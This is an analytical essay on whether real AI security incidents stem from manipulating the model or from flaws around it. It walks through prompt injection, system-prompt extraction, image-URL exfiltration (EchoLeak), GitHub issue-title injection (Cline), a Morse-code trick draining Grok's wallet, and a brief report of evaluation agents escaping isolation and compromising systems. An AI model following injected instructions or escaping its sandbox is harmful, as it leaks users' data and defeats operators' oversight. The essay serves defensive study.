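# How many real-world AI security incidents come from manipulating the model, and how many from weaknesses in the system around it

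## What can fail in an AI product, and what counts as an incident

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies usually build one into a product, such as a support chatbot, a coding assistant or a tool that answers questions about a firm's files. The product has many other parts, such as a website, databases, connections to outside services, accounts and passwords, and records of past conversations. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, define an LLM system as a set of software components that includes a model. They add that such systems have the security problems of ordinary software as well as those the model brings.

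When an AI product leaks data or an intruder gets into it, somebody may have given the model text that made it act against the intent of the operator, the company that runs the product. Alternatively, the code, access rights or data handling outside the model may have failed. An incident can also require both. The distinction matters to whoever pays for prevention, because training the model better won't secure a database that anyone can open.

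### One request from start to finish

Suppose an insurance company gives its claims staff an AI assistant, and a clerk asks it to summarize a customer's claim and email the customer about any missing papers.

The web application receives the text and checks who the clerk is. A stolen password or a faulty login check can let an outsider in, as on any other website. The text box is also the first place where a hostile user can try to manipulate the model.

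Next, an ordinary program, the orchestrator, assembles what the model will receive. It starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer wrote and the clerk isn't shown, such as "answer only questions about claims". Users can sometimes get a model to repeat these instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this prompt extraction in its taxonomy of attacks. It does real damage if the developer put a password in the prompt.

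The orchestrator also searches the company's files and pastes in the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search may return files that the clerk has no right to see, or text that an outsider wrote. For example, the claim file contains the customer's letter, and she could have put anything in it.

The model turns all this into output. That output can be wrong without an attack, or because somebody tampered with the training data, which security researchers call poisoning.

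In this case the output includes a request to send an email. The model cannot send it, so the orchestrator calls a tool that runs under an account with its own credentials. The request can do less harm if that account can open only this clerk's cases than if it can open every claim in the company and write to any address. If the product feeds the tool's result back to the model and lets the next output determine the next step, the product is an agent, and one bad step can lead to more.

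The product then displays the answer or passes it to another program as a command. If the answer contains an image address with data written into it, a browser that loads images automatically can send that data to a stranger's server. Finally, the product logs the question, the pasted passages and the answer. The log therefore holds a copy of the customer's details, perhaps with weaker access controls than the claim file. The whole system runs on cloud servers and third-party code, and the insurer inherits their flaws.

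Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, model a hospital assistant with nearly the same parts. They sort the threats to it into conventional attacks on the platform (such as credential theft), technical attacks on the model, and conversational attacks through prompts or context. They then link these threats into attack paths. In their simplest path to leaked health records, the attacker must first gain control of the channel that carries prompts to the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, before injecting a prompt.

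### How text manipulates a model

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that override the operator's. It is direct if the user types them and indirect if they are in content that the model processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example of the indirect form. A recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, without accessing the recruiter's system himself. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect attack is often the product's own user.

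A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, whereas prompt injection works against the operator's instructions. Reference works disagree on how the two relate. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* contrasts the two and describes jailbreaking as a way past the safeguards that developers write into system prompts. NIST groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as direct prompting attacks, and treats indirect prompt injection as a separate class because a third party carries it out, not the product's main user. Moia and colleagues observe that researchers often use the terms interchangeably.

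A figure for "prompt injection" may or may not include jailbreaks, depending on who compiled it. The wider term "prompt manipulation" covers both injection and jailbreaks. OWASP's 2026 definition of prompt injection is looser still. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it includes a legitimate user's input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, so an accident could qualify.

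SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a dependable fix. In an attack, a visitor types part of a database command into a website, the website inserts that text into its own command, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. It receives the system prompt, the clerk's question and the customer's letter as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token. David C writes that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside the model.

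Developers can mark the parts of a prompt by putting delimiters around a document or labeling its source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such marks as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that this is because models infer where text comes from more by how it sounds than by its label. A command on a web page can therefore pass for the user's if it is written the way users write.

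An earlier paper, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), supports this. It tested nine models that were then state of the art and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for telling instructions from data. Rewording the prompts and retraining the models did not separate the two reliably without making the models too much less useful. Those models are old now, but the newer work describes the same lack of separation.

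Whether the gap is permanent is less clear. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in designs that map instructions and data into the same internal space with no enforced separation. That result would not rule out prevention in a different architecture. David C says only that developers may never fully fix the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it. If that is right, the harm from a successful injection depends heavily on what the rest of the product permits. In the worst case, according to David C, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow.

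### Weaknesses around the model

A surrounding weakness is a fault outside the model that an incident depended on. The hypothetical examples below illustrate the three kinds of fault.

- **Integration failure:** a fault in the code, connectors, plug-ins, dependencies or cloud settings that join the model to other systems. A hotel chain's booking assistant relies on a free software library. An intruder slips a doctored version onto the public download site, the hotel's next update installs it, and the library copies out guests' card numbers.
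- **Permission failure:** access beyond what the task needs, or access that nobody checks. A law firm's research assistant searches the files through an administrator's account. A trainee asks an innocent question about pay policy and gets a summary of the partners' salaries.
- **Data-handling failure:** sensitive data that people store, share, log or enter where it should not be. A nurse pastes a patient's record into a public chatbot to have a letter drafted.

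Nobody manipulated a model in any of these cases. But if the law firm's trainee had asked an innocent question and a planted document had steered the search towards the salary file, the incident would have combined prompt injection with the same permission failure.

Common labels do not always match these distinctions. OWASP has a category called excessive agency, for an AI system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. It overlaps with permission failure but also covers a tool that has a delete function it never needed, or one that acts without a person's approval. Another OWASP category, sensitive information disclosure, is defined by the result. Confidential data can get out through a planted instruction or an open database, so a count of incidents in this category does not separate the two.

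### Vulnerabilities, attempts, demonstrations and incidents

Suppose a letter in a claim file really could make the insurer's assistant email other customers' records to a stranger.

That flaw is a vulnerability whether or not anyone ever uses it, and it may get an entry in CVE, the public register of individual software vulnerabilities. If a fraudster sends in such a letter and the product blocks the email, the insurer has seen an attempt. Similarly, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a forbidden action as a security violation if the system stops it before execution. Attempts can far outnumber attackers. As David C notes, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so one fraudster may leave dozens of failed letters in the logs.

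If a researcher sends the letter to a test account, receives the records and publishes an article, that is a demonstration. It proves that the attack works, at least under the researcher's conditions, but it has no known victim. An incident requires that someone breached a deployed system or that the system caused harm, for example because real customers' records reached a person who should not have them.

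Writers on security do not consistently keep these apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven "real-world attacks" on agents and describes two at length. One used a hidden instruction to plant a false memory in the ChatGPT app, which then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. The other made the coding tool Claude Code leak secrets from a developer's machine through a network command that needed no human approval. Both accounts explain in detail how the attack worked on a real product, but neither names a victim. That hardly matters for the paper's purpose of showing what better design would prevent, but anyone counting incidents would need to look for evidence of harm before including either attack.

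It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as an incident. A user who persuades a chatbot to write something forbidden has got past a restriction, an aim that NIST categorizes as misuse enablement. But no data has leaked and perhaps nobody is worse off, so people who compile lists of incidents will differ on whether to record it.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

A criminal who plants instructions in a document so that a company's assistant leaks files is attacking an AI system. Having a chatbot write phishing emails is using AI as a tool, since the target is somebody's mailbox and the chatbot works as its maker built it. Only attacks on AI systems bear on how AI products fail. Moia and colleagues make the same distinction, covering attacks against LLM systems and leaving out the consequences of misuse. A headline figure for "AI-related attacks" can easily include both.

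Some events fit more than one category. A criminal may jailbreak a chatbot and then use it to write malware. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* summarizes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents in an internal evaluation at OpenAI got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies. The AI was the attacker, and it exploited weaknesses in the software around it.

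### The share in question

An incident here means that somebody breached a deployed LLM product, or that the product caused harm through a security failure. The question is what share of these incidents depended on prompt manipulation, and what share on a weakness in the system around the model. The two shares can total more than 100%, because one incident may depend on both, or less, because incidents caused by poisoned training data depend on neither.

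The answer can change greatly depending on whether we count all entries in a register or only incidents. Suppose an invented register has 100 entries about AI products. Forty concern prompt injection: 30 demonstrations, 8 blocked attempts and 2 incidents. The other 60 concern weaknesses in the surrounding system: 42 vulnerabilities with no known exploitation and 18 incidents. Prompt injection makes up 40% of the entries but only 10% of the incidents (2 of 20). With other numbers, its share of incidents could be larger than its share of entries.

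Incident counts also depend on their source. A vulnerability register lists only flaws that someone found and reported. A survey of companies covers only what respondents know and are willing to admit, and it usually counts companies rather than incidents, so a firm with five breaches may count once. A list that volunteers compile from news reports leaves out incidents the press didn't cover.

Any count of incidents should also come with the period it covers. The term prompt injection dates from 2022, so a database that goes back further includes years when nobody could have filed an incident under that name. Products have also changed since then. An attacker can do much less with a chatbot that only answers questions than with an agent that has an email account, so a count from the chatbot years may be a poor guide to the agents that companies run now.

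## How a cause is assigned when several things went wrong

In most serious attacks on AI products, text gets into the model's input, the model acts on it, and something outside the model lets the result do damage. Anyone counting incidents has to decide which of these steps to call the cause, and that decision can greatly change the share attributed to prompt manipulation, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

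*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common multi-stage attacks are. It divides attacks that start with a prompt into seven stages: getting the instruction into the model's input, jailbreaking, exploring what the system can reach, planting instructions that persist in its memory, taking remote control, spreading to other systems, and the final theft or damage. It reviews 36 prominent studies and incidents involving production systems. At least 21 attacks pass through four or more stages according to the abstract, and at least 15 according to the introduction. Either figure is roughly half. However, many of the 36 are demonstrations. The review also leaves out conventional software exploits, so it cannot show how often the surrounding system fails without any manipulation of the model.

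### Two tests and three classes

Two tests help to sort these cases. The first is whether the incident would still have happened if the model had ignored the attacker's text and everything else had stayed the same. If it would not have, the manipulation was necessary.

The other question is whether the manipulation would have done harm without a weakness in the surrounding system. In this hypothetical case, the attacker's text still works on the model, but the code, access rights and data handling around it have no faults. If harm would still follow, the manipulation was enough by itself.

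The answers give three classes:

- **Manipulation alone:** the manipulation was necessary, and it would have done harm even in a product with no surrounding weakness.
- **Manipulation plus weakness:** the incident needed both, so removing either would have prevented it.
- **Weakness alone:** the incident would have happened without any manipulation, usually because nobody attempted any.

Nagaraja and Bahsi use a formal version of this reasoning in their attack trees. AND means that an attack needs several things at once, such as manipulation of the model and a weakness in the system around it. OR means that any one of several things is enough, and an ordered AND means that one thing must come before another.

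An incident is harder to classify when either of two weaknesses would have been enough to cause it. Suppose a thief persuades a shop's chatbot to reveal other customers' orders, and the same orders were also on an unprotected web page that he never noticed. It makes sense to classify the incident by the route he took, since nobody can know what he would have tried if the chatbot had refused.

Some weaknesses only increase the harm. Suppose a planted letter makes the insurer's claims assistant, whose job includes emailing customers, send a stranger every file it can open. With proper access rights it could have opened only the clerk's own cases, so perhaps thirty files would have leaked instead of three million. Taken literally, the test about surrounding weaknesses puts this incident under manipulation alone, because some files would have leaked anyway. That would hide the excessive access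 that exposed nearly all of them. Someone compiling the counts could reasonably choose manipulation plus weakness, but should state the rule.

Applying the tests also takes more evidence than a news report usually contains. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that causes as different as prompt injection, hidden behavior that someone trained into the model, a malicious plug-in, and ordinary malware in a model package can leave the same trace of tool use or the same loss of data. Investigators need different forensic evidence for each. Matsuoka also warns against combining separate findings, because showing that each step of an attack can work does not prove that anyone carried out the whole attack. An accurate count therefore needs a row for incidents of unknown cause.

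Only some incidents with no attacker fit the classes. The case of the law firm trainee who stumbled on the partners' salaries belongs under weakness alone, because a permission failure explains it. An article by the software security company ReversingLabs on OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks discusses two other problems. A model can give a confidently wrong answer that feeds into other software, or an agent can get caught in a loop and use up a company's budget. The loop counts as weakness alone if the company failed to set sensible spending limits. Either problem falls outside all three classes if nothing around the model was at fault.

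### Ten invented incidents

The incidents in this table are made up, and so are the proportions. They show only how the arithmetic works.

| No. | Invented incident | Manipulation needed? | Weakness needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A seller hides text in a product listing, and a shopping site's assistant recommends the product to thousands of buyers | Yes | No |
| 2 | A user talks an image generator past its restrictions and circulates a fake nude picture of a colleague | Yes | No |
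| 3 | Text in a supplier's invoice makes an accounts assistant send out payroll files that it never needed to open | Yes | Yes (permission) |
| 4 | A visitor gets a chatbot to repeat its system prompt, finds a database password in it and uses the password | Yes | Yes (data handling) |
| 5 | A web page makes a research assistant write private notes into an image address, which the browser then loads | Yes | Yes (integration) |
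| 6 | A stranger downloads chatbot conversations from a database with no password | No | Yes (permission) |
| 7 | A former contractor enters a chatbot's control panel through an account that nobody closed | No | Yes (permission) |
| 8 | An intruder gets into a model server through an outdated plug-in | No | Yes (integration) |
| 9 | A software bug shows customers other people's chats | No | Yes (integration) |
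| 10 | An employee sells card numbers that an AI support tool had copied into its logs | No | Yes (data handling) |

Manipulation was necessary in incidents 1 to 5 (50%) and enough by itself in incidents 1 and 2 (20%). A weakness in the surrounding system was present in incidents 3 to 10 (80%). The 50% and the 80% add up to 130% because incidents 3, 4 and 5 count towards both.

An analyst who wants the shares to total 100% could count each incident that needed both causes as half manipulation and half weakness. Manipulation then gets 2 + (3 × ½) = 3.5 incidents out of ten, or 35%, and weaknesses get 65%. The equal split is only a convention, because nothing about the invoice case shows that the hidden text caused exactly half of it.

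Newspapers could run any of these headlines about the same ten incidents, and all would be true:

- "Half of AI security incidents depend on prompt manipulation"
- "Four in five AI security incidents involve a weakness outside the model"
- "Only one AI security incident in five comes from manipulation alone"

A company that sells prompt filters would probably prefer the first headline, and one that sells access controls would prefer the second.

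The problem is worse if a database allows only one cause per entry. An analyst who always picks the step that started the attack will attribute 50% of the incidents to manipulation, while one who picks the fault the company could have fixed will attribute only 20%, because incidents 3, 4 and 5 then count as weaknesses in the surrounding system. The finished database may just have a field labeled "cause", with no record of which rule the analyst followed.

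### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw that researchers at the start-up Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot is the AI assistant in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and it can search the emails and files its user has access to.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the chain. An attacker sends an employee a normal-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search adds the email to the model's input along with internal material. The model follows the instructions and writes some of that material into the address of an image. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the data out without the employee clicking on anything.

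Microsoft had a filter for injected prompts, another that removed outside links from answers, and a list of the sites the program could load images from. The attack got past all three, and it got around the list by going through a Microsoft service that was on it.

EchoLeak required both injected instructions that manipulated Copilot and a weakness in the surrounding system that let data out. Copilot would have answered the employee's question normally if the instructions had not been there. With the instructions but no way to send data out, it would have shown the employee an odd answer containing data they already had the right to see.

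It is less obvious which weakness to blame. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that answers questions about a company's files needs private data, and most users will want it to read email from outsiders too. The way to send data out seems to be the only part that nobody needed. However, Reddy and Gujral also fault Copilot for putting an outsider's email into the same input as internal files, which they regard as violating least privilege (the rule that a component should get no more access than its task requires). Aim Security's *EchoLeak* notes that organizations could configure Copilot to ignore external email, but that the default probably left most of them at risk.

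Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to five categories in OWASP's 2023 list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. An analyst who had to choose one could defend almost any of them.

The CVE entry gives a single weakness type, but that type has changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77, command injection. A later copy from the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists CWE-74, a broader injection category that also covers attacks on ordinary software. Someone tallying causes by CWE would therefore record an injection, might not notice that it was prompt injection, and would miss the other steps in the attack. The severity rating also depends partly on where the assessor draws the boundary of the flawed component. Microsoft treated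 the damage as reaching beyond that component and scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database treated the damage as contained within it and gave a score of 7.5.

EchoLeak isn't an incident under the definition used here, because there is no evidence that it had a victim. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft told Fortune it had dealt with the flaw before it affected customers. Microsoft's disclosure also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" three days after the CVE entry appeared. Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so outsiders largely have to rely on the company's account.

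Other people use different criteria for what counts as an incident. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, but they also write that coordinated disclosure prevented harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, holds a copy of BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), which calls the flaw "never maliciously exploited".

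*Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, labels a similar flaw in ChatGPT an AI incident, while acknowledging that nobody had confirmed any exploitation. The monitor gives the same label to SearchLeak, a later Copilot flaw that combined prompt injection with web security faults. That entry, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), justifies the label by stating that exploitation came before the patch, but it credits the discovery to the security firm Varonis and identifies no victim. An AI system wrote the explanations in both entries, so the claim of exploitation may be an error and not a considered judgment.

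### Whether manipulation alone exists

One could object that no incident belongs in the class of manipulation alone, because a model's output can cause harm only if somebody has allowed it to affect something.

Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, comes close to this view. He looks for software flaws to earn bug bounties, which are rewards paid by companies, and he argues that prompt injection is almost never the root cause. His example is an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A planted message could make it leak the summary through an image the browser loads, an email the assistant sends, or a web address it visits. Developers can load images only from trusted sites, ask the user before any email goes out, and restrict the addresses the assistant may visit. These measures work outside the model, and they help even if the model still follows the planted message.

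Thacker estimates the share of cases like these at around 95%. The figure is not a count, and it covers vulnerabilities rather than incidents. The label also matters to him for a practical reason, because some companies reject bug reports as duplicates when they all mention prompt injection, even though the underlying bugs need different fixes.

Under the two tests, all of his email examples count as manipulation plus weakness. He would probably agree that both were necessary, but he chooses the part that a developer can repair as the root cause. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the software company FusionAuth, reasons similarly in the ReversingLabs article. He says that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but that permissions determine what it can do afterwards.

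Prompt injection can cause harm even when an AI tool has no permission that anyone could sensibly remove. Thacker's own example is a tool that reads security logs and raises alerts. An intruder who gets text into the logs might cause the model to ignore a real break-in. The tool only reads and reports, so it has no excess access to take away. A person could review every alert, but then the company would have little reason to own the tool. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is a vulnerability in its own right in such cases.

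Jailbreaks can work this way too, because the harm is often the output itself. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists real examples, including fake nude pictures of Taylor Swift that a group made by getting around the filters in a Microsoft image tool.

An image generator has to show people images, so letting it do so is not an excessive permission. It is a permission in a sense, since a model whose output nobody sees can't hurt anyone. But if every permission counted as a weakness, every working product would have one, and the label couldn't be used to tell careful companies from careless ones.

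Some cases are borderline. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also mention researchers who hid requests for praise in their own papers to influence AI reviewers, and they advise developers not to let a model be the sole judge of consequential outcomes. A journal that accepts papers based only on a model's review has arguably given the model more authority than the task requires, so the cause would be both manipulation and a weakness in the surrounding system. If a human editor also reads the paper and the hidden text still tips the decision, manipulation alone seems the better description.

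The main experiment in the same paper raises a similar problem. The researchers put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, told the model to protect it, and had an AI agent under human direction try to talk the model into revealing it. Of 363 models, 296 revealed the code at least once. The attacks involved no tools or stolen passwords. But if the code had been the password to a real database, putting it in the prompt would have been a data-handling failure, and the paper advises against storing secrets there. The same successful manipulation can therefore be classified differently depending on what the developer gave the model access to.

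Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, answers Thacker more directly, arguing that a flaw remains a vulnerability even if its owner has to live with it. The Pope must walk among crowds to do his job, for example, but being close to thousands of strangers is still a vulnerability. Miessler also points out that SQL injection, which exploits the same confusion of commands with data, has its own CWE number. He worries that developers who see the confusion as inevitable will stop looking for designs that avoid it. He concedes that bug bounty programs may need hunters to demonstrate a specific impact before paying them.

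Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, also sees this confusion as the basic flaw. He told Goldman that a long-term fix will require fundamentally redesigning either the models or the applications built on them.

David C combines the two positions. A "confused deputy" is a highly privileged program that an attacker tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable". He concludes that developers should limit the damage by reducing a model's privileges to those of an outsider whenever it processes that outsider's text. So one can believe that the model's flaw is a root cause and still spend most of the security budget on permissions.

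Thacker's rule is more useful to a developer who has to fix a product quickly, because she can change what the product permits but cannot redesign the model. Miessler's rule is better for counting past incidents. If analysts leave out the manipulation whenever they can blame a permission, their figures will not show that many different products failed because of the same flaw.

The dispute affects some figures more than others. Suppose an analyst fully accepts the objection and finds a missing check or limit behind incidents 1 and 2 in the invented set. The share of incidents in which manipulation was enough by itself drops from 20% to zero, the share with a weakness rises from 80% to 100%, and manipulation's share under the equal split falls from 35% to 25%. The share in which manipulation was necessary stays at 50%.

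## Incidents in which the model was manipulated

The chatbots of 2023 could do little except produce text, so someone who manipulated one usually gained nothing more than that text. These early cases therefore come closest to involving manipulation alone. They also did little damage, and it is debatable whether some of them were incidents.

### Early cases close to manipulation alone

In 2023, soon after Microsoft added Bing Chat to its search engine, someone extracted the chatbot's system prompt. According to Akamai's *Prompt Leaking Risks and Prevention Guide*, the leak revealed the chatbot's codename, "Sydney", and its internal rules and capabilities.

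Extracting the system prompt from Microsoft's chatbot did not require a fault outside the model, because the prompt has to be in the model's input and the chatbot has to be able to answer. The case therefore belongs under manipulation alone, provided that leaking a system prompt is a harm. Akamai thinks it is, because a leaked prompt exposes proprietary methods and can help attackers get around the safeguards. But OWASP, quoted by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", which would mean Microsoft lost nothing it should have relied on keeping secret.

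Prompt extraction is so common that a list including every case would soon consist almost entirely of extracted prompts. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public collections of prompts that outsiders have extracted from Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. They also cite Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who examined 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT and found that 92.2% were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

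The other well-known case from 2023 involved a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. A visitor told its sales chatbot to agree with anything the customer said. The chatbot then agreed to sell a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1 and called this a legally binding offer. The vendor withdrew the chatbot. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues record no sale at that price, so the known harm is the loss of the chatbot and some embarrassment.

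This case, if it counts as an incident, also involves manipulation alone. If the chatbot had been able to issue contracts, the same conversation might have lost the dealership a car. An analyst would then reasonably add a permission failure, because a sales chatbot could sign a contract at any price without a check.

In Freysa, a game that ran in late 2024, players paid real money for each message they sent to an AI agent that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to release it. One player eventually persuaded the agent to release it.

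Freysa does not count as an incident here because the organizers invited people to manipulate the agent. The players knew the rules when they paid, and the winner took the prize on offer, so it was more like a bug bounty than a theft. It is instead a demonstration that a model with sole control over money can be persuaded to give it away. The game required the agent to have that control, but at a bank the same arrangement would be a permission failure.

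### Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that can run commands and change files. Many programmers use it through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Tagletech's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) reports that on July 13, 2025 a hacker added code to the extension containing a prompt to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly published the code four days later in version 1.84.0. The extension had nearly a million installs across all versions.

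The hacker got in without manipulating a model. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the extension's build system had a GitHub token that granted too much access. (GitHub is a site where developers store and share code, and a token is a credential that a program uses in place of a password.) The hacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included it. BeyondMachines instead blames what appeared to be a poorly governed process for accepting changes from strangers. AWS's explanation is probably the better one, since AWS could inspect its own systems, but both explanations place the fault outside the model.

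The hacker delivered the prompt only after getting inside, and it apparently never reached a model. AWS found that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so the code changed nothing in customers' systems.

AWS changed its description of the event within days. In the first version of its bulletin, dated July 23, AWS wrote of an attempted code modification that had not affected any end users. In the July 25 version, it acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension. Someone compiling a list of incidents from the first version would have recorded an attempt rather than a breach of the release process that reached customers' machines. According to BeyondMachines, AWS published nothing until the hacker had contacted the news site 404 Media, which ran the story.

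The case counts as an incident because an intruder got code into a shipped AI product, but it belongs under weakness alone. The breach would have been the same even if the model had been trained to ignore the malicious prompt perfectly. If the intruder's code had used correct syntax, the case could have become manipulation plus weakness. It could still end up in a list of prompt injections, because the malicious part was a prompt.

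### Cline

The manipulation probably did work on Cline, another coding assistant. The main source is Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

On December 21, 2025, Cline began using Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort bug reports filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the model could run commands on the machine it ran on. An outsider could therefore make the model run their code by putting instructions in a report's title.

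That machine could read Cline's source code but not change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published a new version of Cline every night. An intruder who tampered with the cache could get code into the nightly job and steal its publishing credentials. Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, writes in *Clinejection* that these credentials gave the same access as those for Cline's regular releases.

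Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, but Cline did not act until Khan published his findings on February 9. It then removed the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. One of these was a token for npm, a public registry from which developers download software packages. Cline deleted the wrong token, but the npm management page showed no active tokens, so the work appeared complete.

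On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. Cline replaced the package about eight hours later.

Someone other than Khan attacked Cline. In a note that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan explains that he tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that another bug hunter came across the test before Khan published it, and used the method on Cline itself.

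Unlike EchoLeak, this attack had victims, although it seems to have done them little harm. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Its title counts each download as a machine, which probably overstates the number of machines, since one developer may download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Rizwan states that the altered package contained no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but it has full access to the computer it runs on, and these users had not agreed to install it.

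There is also some doubt about how the thief got the token. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with an injected title, but publishes no logs of the thief doing it. The security firm Socket called the cache tampering "suspected" in the title of its report. But Rizwan credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, and nobody seems to have proposed another explanation for the theft.

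If the usual account is right, this incident involved both manipulation of the model and several weaknesses in the system around it. The model had command-line access that it did not need for sorting bug reports (a permission failure), and the sorting job shared a cache with the publishing job (an integration failure). Replacing the correct token after the theft would also have prevented the bad release. Rizwan writes that giving a model command-line access while it reads untrusted text amounts to giving that access to every GitHub user.

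Every fix Cline lists is outside the model. Cline removed the AI sorting workflows, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and eliminated long-lived npm tokens. A count that followed Thacker's rule would therefore not record this incident as prompt injection.

### Grok's wallet

In May 2026, an attacker emptied a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Bankr, a service whose bot carries out transactions when users mention it in posts, had set up the wallet automatically, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely.

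CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital token as a gift, which appears to have expanded what the wallet was allowed to transfer. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok reportedly translated it into English in a public reply that mentioned Bankr's bot, and the bot treated the reply as an order to pay. CryptoSlate could not check the original message because the attacker had deleted it.

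The transfer was 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. BeInCrypto values them at roughly $150,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts them at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the funds. The rest, around $30,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation, is in dispute. The OECD monitor labels this an incident, as it did the flaw in ChatGPT's research agent, though only this case involved a financial loss.

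The payment depended on both the manipulation of Grok and a permission failure at Bankr. One could argue that nobody manipulated Grok, because chatbots ordinarily translate Morse code on request, but xAI presumably did not intend it to issue payment orders on behalf of strangers. Without Grok's reply, there would have been no payment. Bankr's bot then accepted a chatbot's public post as sufficient authority to move a six-figure sum. If Bankr had required a person to confirm the transfer, Grok's reply alone would not have triggered it.

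### Instagram accounts and Meta's support assistant

An incident a few weeks later affected far more people, but it is less clear that it involved manipulation. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that word spread on Telegram on May 31 that Meta's AI support assistant would add a new email address to an existing Instagram account as part of a password reset. Attackers used this to take over other people's accounts, and defaced those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. Meta said it had fixed the problem and was securing the affected accounts, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*.

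Roth's *Meta ai support chatbot exploit instagram accounts* summarizes a notice that Meta later filed with the state of Maine. According to the notice, hackers had probably taken over 20,225 accounts, none of which used two-factor authentication. Meta wrote that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code that failed to verify the email address.

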